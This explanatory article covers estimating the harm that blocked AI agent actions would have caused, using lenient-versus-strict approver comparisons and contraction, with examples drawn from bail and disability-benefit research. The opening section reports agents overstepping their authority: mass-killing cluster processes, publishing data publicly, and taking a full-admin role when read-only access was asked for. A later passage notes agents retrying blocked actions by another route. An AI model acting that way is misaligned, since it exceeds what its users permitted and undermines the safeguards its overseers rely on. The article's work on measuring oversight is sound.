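# Using differences between lenient and strict approvers to estimate what blocked AI agent actions would have done

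## Why is the harm of a blocked agent action unknown?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can run commands, edit files, send messages or delete records as well as write text. Companies that deploy agents often have a person or an automated safeguard review proposed actions and allow or block them. Anyone deciding how strict this review should be would want to know how much harm it prevents. That is hard to measure because a blocked action never runs, so it has no consequences to record. Researchers studying bail and disability benefits faced the same problem and made progress by comparing lenient decision-makers with strict ones, a method that may also work for agents.

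Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) lists three incidents that auto mode "prevented" inside the company. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier (a second model that allows or blocks each proposed action) replaces the permission prompts that users otherwise click through. In the first incident, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are groups of programs running on a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs using hundreds of processors. In the second, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the third, Claude was asked for read-only access to billing data and tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control.

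None of these actions ran, so we can only predict the harm they would have done. Anthropic's engineers are probably right that the mass kill would have been expensive, but the command might have failed for lack of permissions. The training jobs might also have resumed from saved checkpoints, losing an hour of work or a week. The administrative role would have done no damage until somebody misused it.

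### Terms and notation

An *agent action* is one step that an AI agent proposes to take with a tool. An *approver* is the person or system that allows or blocks that step. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also uses this term. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* explains that an approver in Inspect can be a person at a terminal, an automatic rule or custom code that consults another model. It can approve, modify, reject or escalate a tool call, or end the run. For measuring harm, it is enough to sort these decisions by whether the proposed action ran. A safeguard with two settings counts as two approvers.

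*Harm if executed* is whether an action would do harm if it were allowed to run. Before anyone counts harmful actions, harm needs a fixed definition, such as data loss discovered within thirty days. The same definition and follow-up must apply to every approver.

The symbols come from Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. Z is the approver who gets the action. D is 1 if the action runs and 0 if the approver blocks it. Y* is harm if executed, 1 for harm and 0 for none. Observed harm is then

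Y = D × Y*

Chen and colleagues record the outcome of a refused case as missing. Recording it as zero suits agent actions better, because a blocked action never runs and so causes no harm itself, and Y then counts the harms that happened. However, a zero can then mean either that the action was blocked or that it ran and did no harm.

| Approver's decision | Harm if executed (Y*) | Observed harm (Y) |
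|---|---|---|
| Allowed (D = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Allowed (D = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked (D = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Blocked (D = 0) | 0 | 0 |

The bottom two rows look identical in any log. One is a disaster averted and the other is an interruption for nothing.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem. Outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels, exist only for the cases that a decision-maker let through, and the decision-maker did not choose those cases at random. For example, a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls meeting the problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a proposed algorithm rejected a loan that the human loan officers had made, the repayment record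 showed whether the borrower defaulted, but when it approved a loan that the officers had refused, there was no record to check. Similarly, an agent log contains outcomes for the actions that ran, including those a stricter safeguard would have stopped, but not for the blocked actions that a looser safeguard would have allowed.

Collecting more of the same data does not help. Chen and colleagues point out that as the sample grows, an error rate computed on the labelled cases converges to the rate among labelled cases, which may differ from the rate in the whole population.

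### Two simple answers, and why they fail

Counting every block as a prevented harm overstates the benefit, since approvers also block actions that would have turned out fine. Some do so by design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a "deliberately conservative" classifier that treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds the job with the closest name and tries to delete it. The classifier blocks this because the job may not be the intended one and could belong to someone else, but presumably it would often have been the right job.

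The same document reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and let through 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, meaning steps that went beyond what the user had authorised. As a rough calculation, if 20 of 10,000 actions would do harm and both error rates carried over, the classifier would block about 17 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. Counting all 57 blocks as prevented harms would then overstate the true number more than threefold. If 200 of the 10,000 were harmful, the classifier would block about 205 actions, and roughly four in five of those blocks would prevent a harm. The share of blocks that prevent harm therefore depends on how common harmful actions are, which is also unknown. Even the selection of the 52 test cases depended partly on judgement, because they came from sessions in which an employee had denied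 the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

In a simulation, researchers can let a prohibited action go through and observe the result. For *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a toy bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and ran it in two versions, one that blocked prohibited transfers and one that recorded them and let them complete. On prompts that required some arithmetic first, the model Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of scenarios in the blocking version but completed one in only 41% in the permissive version. Counting every block as a prevented violation would therefore have overestimated prevented violations by a factor of two. That factor should not be generalized, because the result covers one model under one deliberately stressful condition, and breaking a transfer rule does not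 necessarily cause anyone a loss.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) offers a second comparison of this kind. It tests a guard that checks each tool call against a formally stated policy, using a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. The guard stopped 1,702 calls, while a replay of the unguarded episodes found at least 33 forbidden calls that had run and changed something. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the larger one pools two versions of the guard and may include repeated attempts by agents after a refusal. Even so, a ratio of about fifty to one is hard to reconcile with the idea that each block prevented one harm.

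Company reports tend to record that an action was blocked, but not what it would have done. At Gusto, a payroll firm, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". A classifier that blocked too many harmless actions could produce the same figure. OpenAI has a comparable reviewer for its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use with a snapshot of 720 reviewed actions, of which the reviewer denied seven. In four cases the agent then continued by a safer path, and in three it stopped and asked the user. There is no record of what the seven denied actions would have done.

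A more cautious analyst might assume that the blocked actions would have caused harm at the same rate as the allowed ones, perhaps after matching them by type of command. This usually underestimates the harm. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) explains why with a stylised example from bail. Suppose that judges can see gang tattoos, which predict crime but are not recorded in the court data, and that judges never release a young defendant who has one. An analyst who applies the crime rate of released young defendants to all young defendants is using the rate for those without tattoos, and will badly underestimate the crime that the jailed ones would have committed.

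An invented example shows the same problem with agents. An approver receives 1,000 delete commands that look alike in the log. Of these, 900 harmlessly remove scratch files, and 100 touch a folder that colleagues share, where 30% of deletions destroy something someone needed. The approver has read the conversation and can mostly tell which is which, so it blocks 80 of the shared-folder deletions and, by mistake, 20 of the others. Of the 900 actions that run, 20 touch the shared folder and 6 do harm, a rate of 0.67%. Applying that rate to the 100 blocked actions predicts less than one harm, while counting every block as a harm gives 100. The true number is 24, which is 30% of 80. It lies between the two estimates, but nobody can tell where from the log alone.

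The second bias depends on approvers using their extra information well. Kleinberg and colleagues found that New York judges mostly did not. A rule that released defendants in order of how likely judges were predicted to release them outperformed the judges themselves, which suggests that the unrecorded factors that influenced the judges were "noise, not signal". If an approver's blocks were similarly arbitrary, the harm rate of the allowed actions would be a roughly accurate estimate for the blocked ones.

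Human approvers draw on what D'Amour calls "intangibles", whereas the inputs to an automated approver are usually known. The auto mode classifier, for instance, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic could in principle store exactly what it read, which would remove the hidden information. But if a classifier always makes the same decision on the same inputs, no allowed action will have the same inputs as a blocked one, so the analyst has to extrapolate from allowed actions to blocked ones with different inputs.

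### Learning from a more lenient approver

Another approver's decisions provide better evidence. An approver's *leniency* is the share of assigned actions that the approver allows. If similar actions are assigned almost at random to a lenient approver and a strict one, some of the actions that the strict approver blocks have counterparts that the lenient approver allowed to run. The lenient approver's log records what those counterparts did, which can be used to estimate what some of the blocked actions would have done on average. This doesn't require reviewing any action twice or running a dangerous action just for the experiment. The method doesn't work for actions that both approvers would block. The formula for turning the difference between the two logs into an estimate comes from the bail and disability studies.

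OpenAI may already have some data of this kind. Trębacz and colleagues tested their automated reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it agreed with the users on 99.1% of them. The reviewer would therefore have refused about nine in every thousand actions that users allowed. Those actions had permission to run, so someone could have looked up what followed. The published account reports the approval rate but not how many of those actions caused harm.

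Differences in leniency can arise in three places. The most obvious is among human approvers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among reviewers on the risk of 125 agent actions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement that chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. In a controlled test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session; 143 refused it and the other 910 let it pass. (Only the text of the prompt was dangerous, so this experiment has no harms to count either.)

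Safeguard configurations also differ in leniency. The first stage of the auto mode classifier, a quick filter, would block 8.5% of harmless actions on its own, while Anthropic measured 0.4% for the full two-stage version. A single product therefore contains two approvers of very different leniency. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that users wrote in advance with case-by-case human approval and with an automatic mode. The odds of blocking an overreaching action were about a third as high under the users' rules as under human approval, and a little under half as high as under the automatic mode.

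Approval settings also differ between deployments, meaning the organisations or customer groups that run the same agent under different terms. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* lets an administrator set each tool to run without asking, to ask the user every time or to be unavailable to the agent, so the same deletion may go through at one company and be impossible at another. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August, but enterprise customers still had to opt in. The method depends on how far chance decides which of these approvers reviews an action, which is a separate question.

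A search in December 2026 found no published study that uses differences in approver leniency to estimate the harm of blocked agent actions. Two recent papers are related. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) estimates how reviews of tool calls affect an agent's performance and safety, but it randomises the interventions. *CIVeX* (2026) proposes requiring an agent to have a "causal certificate", an explicit argument about an action's effect, before it changes anything. The argument can use instrumental variables, the family of methods that includes the leniency comparison, but *CIVeX* applies them to the effect of a single tool call and does not use the approver as the instrument.

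## How does comparing lenient and strict approvers give an estimate?

When actions are randomly assigned to a lenient or a strict approver, the lenient one will allow more of them, and more harm will usually follow. Dividing the extra harms by the extra actions allowed gives the harm rate of the actions that only the lenient approver would allow. Economists call this a leniency, judge or examiner design, and over the past two decades they have used it to study courts, benefit offices and hospitals.

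### An invented example with three approvers

Suppose a company has three approvers, A, B and C, for its coding agent's actions. The company randomly assigns each proposed action to one of them until each has reviewed 10,000, and checks for harm during the thirty days after an action runs. All the numbers are invented.

| Approver | Actions assigned | Actions allowed | Leniency | Harms | Harm per assigned action | Harm per allowed action |
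|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 120 | 1.20% | 1.26% |
| B | 10,000 | 8,500 | 85% | 70 | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| C | 10,000 | 7,500 | 75% | 50 | 0.50% | 0.67% |

The rates in the right-hand column are again poor estimates of the harm that blocking prevents. B's rate of 0.82% would predict about eight harms from 1,000 of the actions that B blocked.

A's log supports a much higher estimate. A allowed 1,000 more actions than B from an equally large pile, and A's pile led to 50 more harms. The random draw made the two piles alike, so the 50 extra harms most likely came from the 1,000 extra actions. If so, 5% of those actions were harmful, about six times the rate among the actions B allowed. B blocked roughly 1,000 actions of the same kind in its own pile.

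The same arithmetic works for B and C. B allowed 1,000 more actions than C and had 20 more harms, so 2% of those extra actions were harmful. This is lower than the 5% for A and B, as expected if approvers block the most dangerous actions first, because stricter approvers then also block actions that look fairly safe.

The company can use these figures to weigh the harms a stricter approver prevents against the harmless actions it blocks. Per 10,000 actions, replacing A with B prevents 50 harms and blocks 950 more harmless actions, or 19 needless blocks for each harm prevented. Replacing B with C prevents another 20 harms and blocks 980 more harmless actions, or 49 for each harm prevented. A company that thinks one harm is about as bad as 30 needless blocks should therefore choose B.

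### The formula

A *marginal action* is one that a lenient approver would allow and a stricter one would block. The formula for the harm rate of marginal actions follows from sorting all actions by what A and B would do with them. Write p for an approver's leniency and H for its harm per assigned action. If A would allow everything that B would allow and some more besides, there are three groups:

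- Both approvers would allow a share p_B of the actions. Call the harm rate in this group h_both.
- A would allow and B would block a share p_A − p_B. These are the marginal actions, and h_marginal is their harm rate.
- Both would block the remaining share, 1 − p_A. None of these run, so they add no harm under either approver.

Under A, the actions that both approvers would allow run, and so do the marginal ones. Under B, the marginal ones stop. Harm per assigned action is therefore

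H_A = p_B × h_both + (p_A − p_B) × h_marginal

H_B = p_B × h_both

Subtracting the second line from the first removes h_both, and dividing by the difference in leniency leaves

h_marginal = (H_A − H_B) / (p_A − p_B)

With the numbers for A and B, this is (0.012 − 0.007) / (0.95 − 0.85) = 0.005 / 0.10 = 5%.

*Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025), a guide to the method, gives the same expression for two examiners and calls it the Wald ratio. It is the simplest instrumental variables estimate. An instrumental variable changes a decision, is unrelated to how dangerous the case is, and affects the outcome only through the decision. Here, it is which approver happens to get the action.

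Each harm rate in the numerator must be calculated over all the actions assigned to that approver, including blocked ones. Using harm per allowed action instead would give (0.0126 − 0.0082) / 0.10, or about 4.4%. That is wrong because those rates cover only the actions each approver chose to allow, and the two approvers chose differently. The company therefore needs a record of every action assigned to each approver, but needs outcomes only for the ones that ran.

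### Which actions the estimate describes

The 5% applies only to the marginal actions between A and B. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist proved the general result in 1994 and called the quantity a *local average treatment effect*, the average effect over only those cases whose treatment depends on the instrument. Economists call these cases compliers. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Leniency Designs*, contrast this with a trial that decides every case by coin flip, which would give the average effect over all cases. A leniency design gives no information about cases that both decision-makers would treat alike.

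In the example, B blocked 1,500 actions. About 1,000 of them were marginal, and based on A's log, they would have caused about 50 harms. A would also have blocked the other 500, so we can't estimate their danger from the comparison. Applying the 5% rate to all 1,500 and crediting B with preventing 75 harms would therefore be a mistake.

The company can't tell whether a particular blocked action in B's log was marginal, because that depends on what A would have done with it, but it can work out what marginal actions are like on average. Suppose that 20% of all assigned actions are delete commands, and that A allows 90% of these while B allows 60%. That gap of 30 points is three times the overall gap of 10, so delete commands are three times as common among marginal actions as among all actions, and make up 60% of marginal actions. In that case, the 5% mostly reflects the danger of deletions,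 and the company should hesitate to apply it to a safeguard that blocks emails.

The estimate also depends on which two approvers the company compares. Switching from B to A would let through actions with a harm rate of 5%, while switching from B to C would block actions with a harm rate of 2%. If the company plots the three approvers with leniency on the horizontal axis and harm per assigned action on the vertical axis, the slope of the line between two neighboring approvers is the harm rate of the marginal actions between them. The line from B to A is therefore steeper than the line from C to B. Given enough approvers, the points trace a curve, and economists call its slope at any leniency the marginal treatment effect.

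### Combining many approvers

Courts and benefit offices often have dozens or thousands of decision-makers, each with too few cases for a useful comparison of any two. Researchers then combine all the differences in leniency into one estimate. When every approver has the same caseload, the combined formula is

estimate = sum of (H_j − H_k) × (p_j − p_k) / sum of (p_j − p_k)²

where both sums run over every pair of approvers j and k. Since H_j − H_k equals the pair's marginal harm rate multiplied by p_j − p_k, the estimate is an average of the pairwise harm rates in which each pair's weight is the square of its leniency gap. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain the squares by the size of the groups: the gap is the share of cases that are marginal for that pair, so pairs with more marginal cases count for more. If caseloads differ, pairs of busy approvers gain further weight.

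| Pair | Leniency gap | Extra actions allowed | Extra harms | Harm rate of marginal actions | Squared gap | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0.01 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 0.10 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 0.01 | 1/6 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 2,000 | 70 | 3.5% | 0.04 | 4/6 |

The weighted average is 5% × 1/6 + 2% × 1/6 + 3.5% × 4/6 = 3.5%. In this example it equals the plain harm rate of the 2,000 actions between A and C, but only because the three approvers are evenly spaced. If C instead allowed 65% of its actions and had 30 harms, the marginal actions between B and C would still have a harm rate of 2%, and the 3,000 actions between A and C would have a rate of 3%. The weighted estimate would be slightly below that 3%, at 2.9%, because the wide gap between B and C would get more weight.

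The bigger problem is that a combined figure may not fit any decision the company faces. If the company uses B today, it could loosen its rule towards A or tighten it towards C. The relevant harm rates are 5% and 2%, so 3.5% would be misleading either way. If the company has only a few approvers who each handle many actions, it should report each pair separately. If it has many approvers, it will probably have to combine the pairs and correct the usual estimators for small caseloads.

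### Four assumptions

The formula for two approvers works only if four assumptions hold, all of which come from the general theory of instrumental variables. Each assumption corresponds to a step in the derivation above.

*Relevance* means that approvers differ in leniency. Chyn and colleagues require at least two examiners with different rates, each handling more than a negligible share of the cases. If A and B allowed the same share of actions, the formula would divide by zero. A very small difference makes the estimate highly sensitive to chance. With a gap of one percentage point, ten extra chance harms among A's 10,000 actions would raise the estimate by ten percentage points. The company can check relevance in its own logs because it sees every decision, but the other three assumptions involve things that no log fully records.

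*Independence* means that which approver gets an action is unrelated to how dangerous the action is and to how each approver would decide on it. The derivation uses the same h_both for both piles, which is valid only under this assumption. Suppose A works during the hours when the agent does riskier jobs, so the actions that both approvers would allow cause 30 more harms in A's pile than in B's. Then only 20 of A's 50 extra harms come from marginal actions, and the true rate is 2%, but the formula still gives 5%. Sometimes cases are assigned by chance only within groups. Chyn and colleagues describe a court in which one set of judges takes turns on weekdays and another set on weekends. Researchers can still compare judges within each set.

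*Exclusion* means that the approver affects harm only by allowing or blocking the action. In a study of convictions, a bail judge who also decides whether a defendant gets a court-appointed lawyer would break this assumption, since the lawyer may affect the verdict as much as the release does. A patent examiner who advises applicants would break it in a study of how patents affect companies. With AI agents, an approver that edited commands to make them safer before allowing them would lower h_both for its own pile, and the formula would wrongly attribute the resulting difference in harm to the marginal actions.

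*Monotonicity* means that a more lenient approver would allow every action that a stricter one allows. Without it, the derivation would need a fourth group for actions that B would allow but A would block. Monotonicity can fail even when one approver is more lenient overall, since that approver might be relaxed about file deletions but strict about emails. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Edward Vytlacil, explain that the assumption is equivalent to all decision-makers ranking cases in the same order and differing only in their cutoffs. They consider this a strong assumption because examiners may weigh several criteria differently and some are better at the job.

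If monotonicity fails, the formula can give an impossible harm rate. Suppose A allows 1,200 actions that B blocks, of which 60 are harmful, and B allows 200 that A blocks, of which 80 are harmful. The leniency gap is still 1,000 actions, but A now has 20 fewer harms than B, so the formula gives a harm rate of −2%. Smaller disagreements would distort the estimate less and might go unnoticed. Researchers have developed tests for such disagreements, as well as weaker versions of the assumption that allow some of them.

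Even if exclusion and monotonicity fail, the difference in harm per assigned action, 0.5 percentage points between A and B, still estimates the effect of using A instead of B, as long as independence holds. That effect includes everything the approvers do, such as editing commands or disagreeing about emails. A company choosing between two safeguards may need only this difference. It would need the full ratio to estimate how dangerous the blocked actions were, or what a third safeguard with a different leniency would do.

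### Where the design came from

People noticed long ago that similar cases can get very different decisions. Chyn and colleagues begin their guide with a 1932 study of New Jersey judges, in which the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to that courtroom and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%. The same study described an experiment in which more than a hundred mathematics teachers marked the same exam paper and gave it scores from 28 to 92. This was plainly unfair to the defendants and pupils. Much later, economists realised that it also resembled a randomised trial, because chance had given similar people different treatment.

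Chyn and colleagues credit Jeffrey Kling with pioneering work in 2006. Kling studied how the length of a prison sentence affects earnings after release. People who get long sentences tend to differ in other ways that affect their earnings, so simply comparing them with people who get short sentences would not isolate the effect. Kling instead used the rules that assign offenders to judges, which expose similar offenders to harsher or milder sentencing. The method then spread widely, and a survey in the appendix to Chyn and colleagues' paper lists 136 economic studies. The decision-makers in these studies include radiologists, child protection workers, patent examiners, emergency call-takers and, in one case, mission chiefs of the International Monetary Fund.

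#### Bail

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, and on what terms. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, studied about 420,000 criminal cases from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County between 2006 and 2014. They matched most defendants to tax records to track employment as well as later arrests.

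Bail judges in both places work in rotation, so the judge a defendant meets depends mostly on when the hearing takes place. Assignment is not fully random, because judges sometimes swap shifts, and because drunk-driving arrests cluster in the evenings and on particular days, so a judge who often works evenings sees more of them. Dobbie and colleagues therefore compared defendants within the same court and similar time slots. They dropped weekday cases from Miami-Dade because judges there rotate only at weekends. The exclusion assumption is more plausible because a separate process assigned trial judges, so having a lenient bail judge did not make a defendant more likely to face a lenient trial judge.

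Bail magistrates in Philadelphia each handle enough cases for researchers to measure their leniency precisely. Stevenson (2016) examined 331,615 cases heard by only eight magistrates, an average of about 41,000 each. Stevenson argued that the magistrates had little influence on how a case ended except through the bail decision, since the rest of the hearing was a formality.

The leniency comparison found that detention had no net effect on future crime, even though detained defendants were rearrested more often. Among the defendants whom Dobbie and colleagues could follow for two years, police rearrested 46.2% of those initially detained and 39.8% of those released. This gap probably arose because judges tended to detain people who were already more likely to be rearrested. Detention did raise the chance of conviction, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, and it reduced later employment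 in the formal economy. These estimates apply to defendants whom some judges would detain and others would release, not to those whom every judge would detain.

#### Disability benefits

*Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) gives the clearest worked example. Social Security Disability Insurance pays Americans whose health prevents them from doing substantial work. Economists had disagreed for decades about how many recipients would have worked without it. Rejected applicants are an imperfect comparison group because they are usually healthier than successful ones, and many had weaker work records before they applied.

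State offices send each application to an examiner. Maestas and colleagues interviewed managers at 12 offices, which together handled 40% of the claims in 2006, and learned that a computer program assigned nearly all cases to examiners in turn. There were exceptions for terminal illness, and some offices gave new examiners cases with particular kinds of medical condition while they trained. The researchers adjusted for both factors, which were recorded in the data, and compared examiners only within the same office.

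Their data covered 2.2 million applications and about 8,700 examiners, or roughly 250 applications each. Examiners at the 1st percentile of leniency allowed 17% of claims, and those at the 99th allowed 64%. Some of that spread came from differences in the cases, and adjusting for them reduced the standard deviation of leniency from 10 percentage points to 6. With so many applications, that was still more than enough variation for an estimate.

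A refusal was often not final, because many applicants appealed and won. For people who applied in 2005, going from an examiner who allowed nobody to one who allowed everybody would have raised the chance of eventually receiving benefits by only 20.4 percentage points. It would have lowered the chance of having a job two years later by 5.7 points. The ratio is the same as in the agent example, with employment in place of harm:

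−0.057 / 0.204 = −0.28

Benefits therefore reduced employment among marginal applicants by 28 percentage points. The same calculation for the 2006 applicants gives almost exactly the same result, −0.069 / 0.243 ≈ −0.28. Comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants, with the usual statistical adjustments, had given a reduction of 34 or 35 points.

About 23% of applicants were on the margin, meaning that their final result depended on which examiner in their office they got. Another 57% would have received benefits with any examiner, and 20% with none. The 23% figure depends on a handful of examiners with extreme rates. Without the strictest and most lenient 1% of examiners, the marginal group shrinks to just under 11% of applicants. Giving every case to an examiner of average leniency would have changed the result for only 2%.

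The effect also varied widely within the marginal group, around the average of 28 points. It was close to zero for marginal applicants with the most severe impairments and about 50 points for those with the least severe. Likewise, the answer in the agent example was 5% or 2%, depending on the point on the leniency scale. The average effect also shrank over time, and for the 2005 applicants it had fallen to 16 points four years after the decision.

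The exclusion assumption was harder to defend, because a strict examiner could also reduce employment by a route other than the final decision on benefits. Strict examiners refused more people, who then spent months or years on appeals. Applicants cannot work much during an appeal without risking their claim, and a long time out of work may make it harder to find a job. This would make benefits appear to reduce employment less than they did. Using an outside estimate of how quickly job prospects decay, Maestas and colleagues calculated that correcting for this easily overlooked side effect would raise the estimated effect of benefits from 28 points to 35 or 36. The corrected figure is slightly higher than the estimate from the simple comparison that the design was meant to improve on.

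Eric French and Jae Song (2014) applied the design to a later stage of the same system, where administrative law judges hear appeals. Maestas and colleagues report that French and Song found that employment among people the judges allowed would have been 26 percentage points higher if they had been refused. The data came from the 1990s and covered a different group of applicants. It is encouraging that the two results are close, but the worry about time out of work remains, since people refused at that stage can also appeal further.

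### What carries over to agent actions

The formula and the four assumptions still apply, but the ratio estimates a simpler quantity. In the benefits case, a person might work or not under either decision, and benefits can change whether they do. Researchers write Y(1) for the outcome with benefits and Y(0) for the outcome without them, and the leniency design estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0). A fall of 28 percentage points in employment could mean that benefits led 28% of marginal applicants not to work. It could also mean that benefits led 33% not to work and enabled another 5% to work, perhaps because the money paid for treatment.

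A blocked agent action does no direct harm, so Y(0) is always zero and Y(1) − Y(0) is the action's harm if executed. The ratio is therefore an ordinary rate. A result of 5% means that 50 out of 1,000 marginal actions do harm, not that more do harm while others prevent it. The rate must lie between 0% and 100%, so if a more lenient approver had fewer harms than a strict one, by more than chance could explain, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

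In the courts, the nearest equivalent to harm if executed is misconduct before trial. Chyn and colleagues' model of a bail judge's decision includes a variable for whether a defendant would commit misconduct if released. A defendant who stays in jail until trial cannot skip the hearing, but 41% of the initially detained defendants in the Dobbie study got out before their cases ended. This is why 12.1% of the initially detained defendants failed to appear in court, compared with 17.9% of those initially released. Blocks on agent actions can also be temporary, for example when a user runs the blocked command by hand an hour later. The company then has to decide whether to count any resulting harm against the approver, and it must apply the same rule to A, B and C.

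The simplification covers only direct harm. Blocking also delays users and leaves work unfinished, and both can happen whether or not an action runs. To learn how much a block delays a task, the company would have to estimate a difference between two outcomes, as the benefit studies did. It could use the same random draw and divide the difference in task time between A and B by their difference in leniency.

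## How can a stricter blocking rule be tested with contraction?

The leniency ratio describes a company's existing approvers. Before switching on a new, stricter safeguard, a company can use *contraction*, a method from *The Selective Labels Problem*, to estimate how much harm the safeguard would prevent. The analyst starts with the actions that the most lenient approver allowed, identifies which ones the stricter rule would have blocked, and subtracts the harms those actions caused. All of those actions ran, so their outcomes are on record.

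### The algorithm

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed contraction to compare a predictive model with human decision-makers who may have seen things the model could not, and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. For agent actions, the steps are:

1. Find the most lenient approver and take every action assigned to it.
2. Set aside the actions it blocked. They stay blocked, and their outcomes stay unknown.
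3. Use the model to give each allowed action a risk score, and sort the actions from riskiest to safest.
4. Pick a target approval rate. Block actions from the top of the list until the share of assigned actions still allowed falls to the target.
5. Count the harms among the actions that are left, and divide by all the actions assigned to the approver, including blocked ones.
6. Compare the result with the harm per assigned action of a real approver whose leniency equals the target.

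If the most lenient approver received n actions and allowed a of them, and the target approval rate is r, then step 4 blocks

a − r × n

further actions. In the invented example with approvers A, B and C, the most lenient is A, who allowed 9,500 of 10,000 actions. Matching B's approval rate of 85% means blocking another 9,500 − 0.85 × 10,000 = 1,000.

Suppose that the 1,000 highest-scoring actions in A's log include 80 of its 120 harms. Blocking them leaves 40 harms, or 0.40% of assigned actions. B had 70 harms at the same approval rate, so A followed by the model would prevent 30 more harms than B does. Based on the leniency ratio, the 1,000 extra actions B blocks would cause about 50 harms, fewer than the 80 caused by the 1,000 actions the model blocks.

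The company can repeat the exercise at other approval rates, again with invented numbers:

| Further actions blocked from A's log | Approval rate | Harms left | Harms under a real approver at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 120 | 120 (A) |
| 400 | 91% | 70 | no such approver |
| 1,000 | 85% | 40 | 70 (B) |
| 2,000 | 75% | 20 | 50 (C) |

The second row shows the same advantage in another way. The model reduces harm to B's level by blocking 400 more actions than A does, while B blocks 1,000 more than A.

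The risk score can come from anything the company can run on a logged action, such as a statistical model, a list of forbidden commands or another language model's rating. If the company trains a model to produce the score, it has to use different actions for training from the ones the model then ranks. Otherwise, a flexible model can memorise which of A's actions went wrong, and would seem to catch nearly all 120 harms while being useless on new ones. Training only on allowed actions may well produce a worse model, since the training data has no examples of what approvers stop. That doesn't bias the test, because a worse model will leave more harms in A's log.

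### Why contraction needs no outcomes for blocked actions

Contraction only changes decisions from "allow" to "block", so the log already contains every outcome needed to test the stricter rule. Kleinberg and colleagues designed their study of bail around the fact that they could measure the effect of jailing people whom judges had released, but not the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed.

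Many other ways of evaluating a model on such data do require guesses. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that existing computer science methods assume the recorded data capture everything relevant that influenced the original decisions, and warns that evaluations can mislead when this is false. Contraction doesn't need that assumption, because the recorded outcomes of the actions A allowed are correct even if A blocked other actions for reasons that don't appear in the log.

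The approvers don't need to agree on which actions are most dangerous either, so the method doesn't require monotonicity. It still requires independence, because comparing the rule's 40 harms with B's 70 is fair only if A and B received similar sets of actions. Without random assignment, the company could still say that the rule would have cut harms from 120 to 40 among the actions A received, but not that the rule does better than B.

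The subtraction is correct only if blocking an action prevents its harm. A complication specific to agents is that they may respond to a block by trying another command that does the same damage. More than 40 harms would then remain.

### The price

Contraction can test only rules stricter than approver A, the most lenient one. Approver A blocked 500 actions, and the procedure does not show whether they were dangerous. The company therefore cannot use contraction to evaluate a rule that allows 97% of actions, or to find out whether A is too strict.

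Standard corrections for unrepresentative samples don't remove this limit, because they assume that every type of case has some chance of appearing in the labelled data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the cases that people find easiest to refuse never appear in that data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible values for certain measures of error when the decision-maker may have seen information that the data don't include. To get a single figure, the paper has to assume that no such information matters and that every type of case had a real chance of being let through.

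The limit also means that the company has tested a combined rule, in which A reviews each action first and the model then reviews whatever A allowed. The 40 harms are the result for that rule, and the model alone at the same approval rate would be a different rule. Suppose the model's 1,500 riskiest actions, out of all 10,000, include only 400 of the 500 that A blocked. The model alone would let the other 100 run, and they might do no harm or a great deal. Contraction gives the right answer for the model alone only if the model would also block everything that A blocked. A company can avoid the problem by deploying the combined rule it tested, with A still reviewing first.

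### Bail judges in New York

The best-known application is Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail decisions by judges in New York City. It covered 758,027 defendants who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and needed such a decision. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released later failed to appear in court. Judges were supposed to consider only this risk under New York law, so "crime" in the main results means failing to appear.

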